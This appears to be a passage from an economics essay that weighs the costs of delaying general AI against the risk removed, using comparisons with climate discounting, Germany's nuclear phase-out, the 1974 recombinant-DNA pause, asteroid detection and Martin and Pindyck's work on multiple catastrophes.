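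Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Jones's test multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years of spending, and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best spending is zero. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3.

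The factor of 10 in that test appears to be a mistake in the March 2025 draft. The draft measures the benefit in years of GDP but the cost as a share of ten years' GDP, which makes spending look ten times too cheap. A year's GDP removes half of the removable risk whether people spend it at once or over a decade, so they would give up one year of GDP for a benefit worth 0.3 years. The baseline answer has the same problem. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, but removing all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years.

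With matching units, the best level of spending is zero in the baseline, about 2.7 percent of GDP a year if the starting risk is 3 percent, and 15.8 percent if the starting risk is 10 percent. These corrected figures are not Jones's. The 1.8 percent from the simple formula also falls to about 0.2 percent if the spending lasts ten years.

These corrected answers still depend on a guess about how much spending reduces risk. Jones assumes that spending an entire year of US output would reduce risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. If spending 1 percent of a year's output could reduce risk by the same amount, the benefit would be about 30 times the cost.

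Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic about how much risk spending can remove. They propose a $400 billion programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and expect it to lower the chance of a global catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their best guess is 0.5 points. The programme costs about $1,200 per American, which is $12,000 each per percentage point if it achieves only the minimum reduction and $2,400 if their best guess is right.

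Delay can be about as cheap, if researchers use the time well for safety work. Suppose a 3 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, as in the earlier example, so a ten-year delay removes about two percentage points. If output later catches up, the delay costs $7,000 per person, or $3,600 for each point. If the gap in output lasts, each point costs $25,000 per person. At Jones's level of effectiveness, spending to reduce the same starting risk would cost more than $100,000 per person for each point.

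It makes sense to fund the cheapest safety work before giving up any growth. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about $30 per American, which is less than 0.5% of the cost of the cheaper ten-year delay. But money can't speed up all of the work, since new researchers need training and some experiments must wait for the results of others. A delay would give time for both, provided that someone pays for the research.

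### Climate change and the discount rate

Economists disagreed about how much to pay to slow climate change, even when they used similar science. In 2006, a British government review led by Nicholas Stern put the damage from each extra ton of carbon emissions at $311. William Nordhaus's own model put the best carbon price at $17. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), he traced much of the difference to discounting.

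| Calculation | Yearly discount on future people's welfare | γ | Carbon price per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's model | 3%, falling slowly | 1 | $17 |
| Nordhaus's model with Stern's discount | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| Nordhaus's model with Stern's discount and a higher γ | 0.1% | 2.25 | $20 |
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | $311 |

The discount on welfare is only part of the discount on money. If people will be richer in the future, an extra dollar will also be worth less to them. The two parts add up as follows:

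discount rate on money = discount on welfare + γ × growth in income per person.

Stern's inputs give a discount rate of 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 percent, the rate that *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) cites. Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match the return on ordinary investments, which was about 5 percent. With income growing at 2 percent a year, he could get 5 percent from a welfare discount of 3 percent and a γ of 1, or from no welfare discount and a γ of 2.5. This is why raising γ brings the carbon price back down to $20.

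Stern defended the low rate on ethical grounds, arguing that a person's welfare shouldn't count for less because that person is born later. The review allowed a discount only for the chance that humanity goes extinct first. Nordhaus replied that the low rate has absurd consequences. For example, it would justify spending 15 percent of a year's world consumption today to prevent climate change from reducing output by 0.01 percent from 2200 onward. Nordhaus also asked why people today should sacrifice for descendants who would be far richer. Stern's own projections had consumption per person rising from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200, and the worst climate damage would lower the 2200 figure only to $81,000.

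Market returns are only a partial answer to Stern, because they mostly reflect how people treat their own future, not what they owe to others. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, took a middle position. He was sceptical of Stern's analysis but argued that economists know much less about the right interest rate than they assume.

The climate debate applies only partly to AI because the timing is reversed. Climate policy costs money now and mostly helps people later, whereas delaying AI protects people now and, if output stays lower than it would have been, puts much of the cost on richer people later. Nordhaus's point about rich descendants therefore favours delay. A low discount rate gives more weight to the lasting loss of output, but also to the future generations that an extinction would prevent.

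Climate policy doesn't give a clear price per percentage point of risk, because carbon prices are set per ton of emissions and most of the damage is not deaths. It does show that the choice of how to discount the future can change the answer ninefold, even when the science stays the same.

### When the worst case decides everything

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the whole dispute about discounting might matter less than the small chance of an extreme disaster. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, started from 22 studies of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. On average, they gave a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C. He then added the effect of warming that releases more greenhouse gases from thawing soils:

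1. Without any feedback, a doubling would warm the Earth by 1.2°C. With a feedback strength of *g*, the warming is 1.2 / (1 − g).
2. Warming of 7°C corresponds to a *g* of 0.828.
3. Gases from soils would add about 0.067 to *g*, making it 0.895.
4. The warming is then about 11.5°C.

Weitzman rounded this to a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, and called the figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". His larger point was about "fat-tailed" distributions, in which the chance of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. If the harm grows faster than the chance falls, the expected loss has no limit, and a cost-benefit calculation has no answer.

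Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. It arises because nobody has enough experience of extreme events to rule them out. To get a finite answer, he had to put a value on civilisation's survival, similar to the value of a statistical life but for everyone at once. The answer then depends mostly on that value.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail alone doesn't make the loss infinite. The tail must be very fat or people extremely averse to risk, and utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. That last assumption has the strange consequence that people would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision had a million zeros after the decimal point. Nordhaus also found that the distribution of past collapses in consumption didn't have a fat enough tail to make the loss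 infinite.

Nordhaus's other objection, which is more useful for AI, is that the theorem describes how bad the world might be but includes no policy. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they make no difference to the choice between policies. Likewise, a delay to AI should get credit only for the disasters it would prevent.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was more committed to the simple ideas behind his argument than to the theorem's details, and those ideas seem the right part to keep. Climate scientists have since narrowed the range of likely warming, and in 2021 the UN climate panel judged more than 5°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide very unlikely. His original temperatures now look too high, but a model that left out extreme outcomes altogether could still lead to far too little caution.

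The break-even calculation for AI already centres on extinction. The loss it assigns to extinction is finite because it values each death at about 180 years of an average person's consumption. The loss becomes infinite only if future lives count without limit.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Caution can also kill people. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed eight of its 17 nuclear reactors almost at once, and it closed the last in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated what the closures cost. They used hourly power station records to work out how the electricity system would have run with the reactors open, and found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost power.

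"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out", a 2019 working paper, estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year. More than 70 percent of that came from about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The version published in 2022 gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

Twelve billion dollars a year is about $150 for each German. To justify that cost at $100,000 per percentage point, the closures would have had to cut the average person's yearly risk of death by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1,200 deaths a year. The World Health Organization has estimated that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. The phase-out would have had to prevent an accident of that size every three or four years, or roughly every 12 years at the bottom of the published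 range.

If the closed reactors instead had a 1 in 100 chance of such an accident each year, which would already be alarming, the closures would prevent 40 deaths a year at $300 million each. That comes to $3 million per percentage point, 30 times the calculated price.

These figures leave out some reasons for closing reactors, such as nuclear waste and the risk that an accident makes land uninhabitable. They also depend on what replaced the reactors. If Germany had closed coal plants first, the policy would have caused far fewer deaths.

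Delaying general AI could have similar victims, including people who die of diseases the AI would have cured. Like the victims of air pollution, they would be hard to identify, so a government might overlook them. But a catastrophe from general AI could kill billions of people, while a reactor accident might kill thousands. Engineers can also use decades of operating records to help estimate the chance of a reactor accident, and general AI has no such records. The German case is a good reason to count the harm from waiting, but it is little help in judging whether that harm is larger than the benefit.

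### A pause in genetic engineering and a search for asteroids

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread drug resistance or cancer. The voluntary halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, researchers agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. US health authorities issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested the danger was smaller than people had feared.

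No one measured how much the halt reduced the risk, so its cost per percentage point of risk removed is unknown, though the total cost was probably small. By the basic calculation, a seven-month delay to general AI would cost about $24 per person if output then caught up. Like a delay to general AI, the halt covered only part of a field, stopping a few kinds of experiment while other biology continued.

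Berg and his colleagues had an easier task than anyone trying to delay AI today. A small number of mostly publicly funded laboratories did the research, and no large company depended on it. The biologists could also describe exactly which experiments to stop, whereas the line between narrow and general AI is unclear. The short halt succeeded partly because the conference gave it an end point and rules to replace it.

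Some catastrophe risks can be reduced cheaply, as asteroid detection shows. In 1998, NASA set out to find at least 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and it reached that goal about 12 years later. It spent roughly $4 million a year for most of that time, or around $50 million in total. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide hitting Earth at 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but 1 in 120,000 in the next century, because astronomers now know the paths of most of these asteroids.

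The search therefore lowered the estimated chance of an impact by about 0.016 percentage points at a cost of 17 cents per American, or about $10 per percentage point. Even if such an impact would kill only one person in ten, the price is about $100 per percentage point of death risk, a thousandth of the calculated price.

NASA achieved this by finding that the large asteroids it could track were not about to hit the Earth, not by moving any of them. Research that measures the danger from AI could be valuable for the same reason, but asteroids follow predictable orbits, and nobody has an equally reliable way to predict what a new AI system will do.

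### Why catastrophes cannot be priced one at a time

A society that paid the full value of avoiding every possible catastrophe would run out of money. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it may be wrong to avert a disaster even when the benefit of doing so, considered alone, exceeds the cost.

In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve future consumption unless people prevent them. People live for two periods, and γ is 2. They would give up 40 percent of their consumption in both periods to avert one disaster, and 60 percent, not 80, to avert both, because each further sacrifice hurts more when they have less left.

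Now suppose that averting each disaster costs 35 percent of consumption. Each looks worthwhile at first, since 35 is less than 40. But once people have paid for one, they would give up only a third of what remains to avert the other:

(0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.33.

This is less than 0.35, so they should avert one disaster and accept the other. Averting both is still better than averting neither.

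Preventing one disaster is also worth more when there are other dangers. People would give up 33 percent to avert a disaster if it were the only one possible, and 40 percent if a second also threatened. The second disaster would leave them poorer, and a loss hurts poorer people more.

Martin and Pindyck then apply the method to seven real dangers, expressing costs and benefits as permanent shares of consumption. They describe the numbers as speculative.

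| Catastrophe | Cost of averting it | What people would pay, γ = 2 | Avert it? γ = 2 | What people would pay, γ = 4 | Avert it? γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major epidemic | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
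| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Every benefit in the table is larger than the matching cost, but averting all seven catastrophes is not the best choice at either value of γ. It would be the best choice only if both γ and the discount on the future were low. Greater risk aversion adds the climate catastrophe to the list of those worth averting, because it is unlikely but very severe, with a 0.4 percent chance of happening each year and an average loss of 20 percent of consumption. Averting it would cost 4 percent of consumption forever, or 1 percent for each tenth of a percentage point of yearly risk removed.

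Some of these disasters would mainly kill people and do little harm to survivors' incomes. The 1918 flu killed about 4 or 5 percent of people in Europe and the United States but had very little effect on GDP. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, add such deaths to their model and find that people would permanently give up more than 10 percent of their consumption to avert major pandemics. Part of that willingness comes from the background risk of economic disasters.

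The same reasoning raises the break-even for delaying AI, though usually not by much. Averting all seven dangers would take about 16 percent of consumption, so losing income to a delay would hurt more. With γ at 2, the break-even for a ten-year delay with a lasting gap would rise from 0.49 to about 0.6 percentage points. The increase is larger if general AI would bring explosive growth, because a delay would then give up much more income.

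In Martin and Pindyck's examples, other disasters make safety more valuable because they leave people alive but poorer. A second threat of extinction can have the opposite effect, because it leaves less future to save by removing the first.

### Whether governments follow the calculations

Governments pay inconsistent prices to save lives. The US Department of Transportation's main value for 2021 was $11.8 million per life, or $118,000 per percentage point of death risk. American researchers who judge medical treatments often use a limit of $50,000 for each year of life in good health. For someone with 40 years left, that is $2 million, or $20,000 per percentage point. Shulman and Thornley point out that nobody has a principled reason for the medical figure, which dates from the 1990s and has not kept up with inflation.

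The US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have both recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because people dread cancer more. Shulman and Thornley suggest that preventing deaths from a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic should also be valued more highly. If the same applied to deaths from AI, a smaller cut in risk would justify a delay.

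Spending on rare disasters is well below what these prices would justify. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion in lost output and lives. If a pandemic of that size has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, cutting that chance by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year. The Biden administration asked for $88 billion over five years, or about $18 billion a year, to prepare for pandemics and other biological threats, and Congress did not approve it. Nordhaus wrote in 2006 that even his modest climate programme would go far beyond what the world was doing.

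Germany's nuclear phase-out, by contrast, appears to have cost far more than the risk justified. The public had just seen the accident at Fukushima, while the deaths from coal went mostly unnoticed. Governments seem to respond more to recent and visible disasters than to expected deaths.

Elected officials may ignore a danger that is unlikely to appear before the next election, so this record doesn't show that the calculated price of $100,000 is wrong. Even if governments spend too little on other dangers, that doesn't show that delaying AI would be worthwhile, because a government can neglect one risk and overreact to another.

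The record does help predict what governments will do with AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can make humanity safer in the long run. As people get richer, they value safety more, so a sensible government sacrifices more income for it. Under such a policy, risk rises at first and later falls, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner. In their model, faster progress also shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage, although it may not help when the danger comes from the act of developing a technology.

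That argument depends on richer governments buying more safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough. Rich countries were poorly prepared for Covid-19 despite repeated warnings about pandemics, so relying on wealth alone to make AI safe would be unwise. A delay has the same weakness, because a government that neglects safety when growth is fast may also neglect it while AI is on hold.
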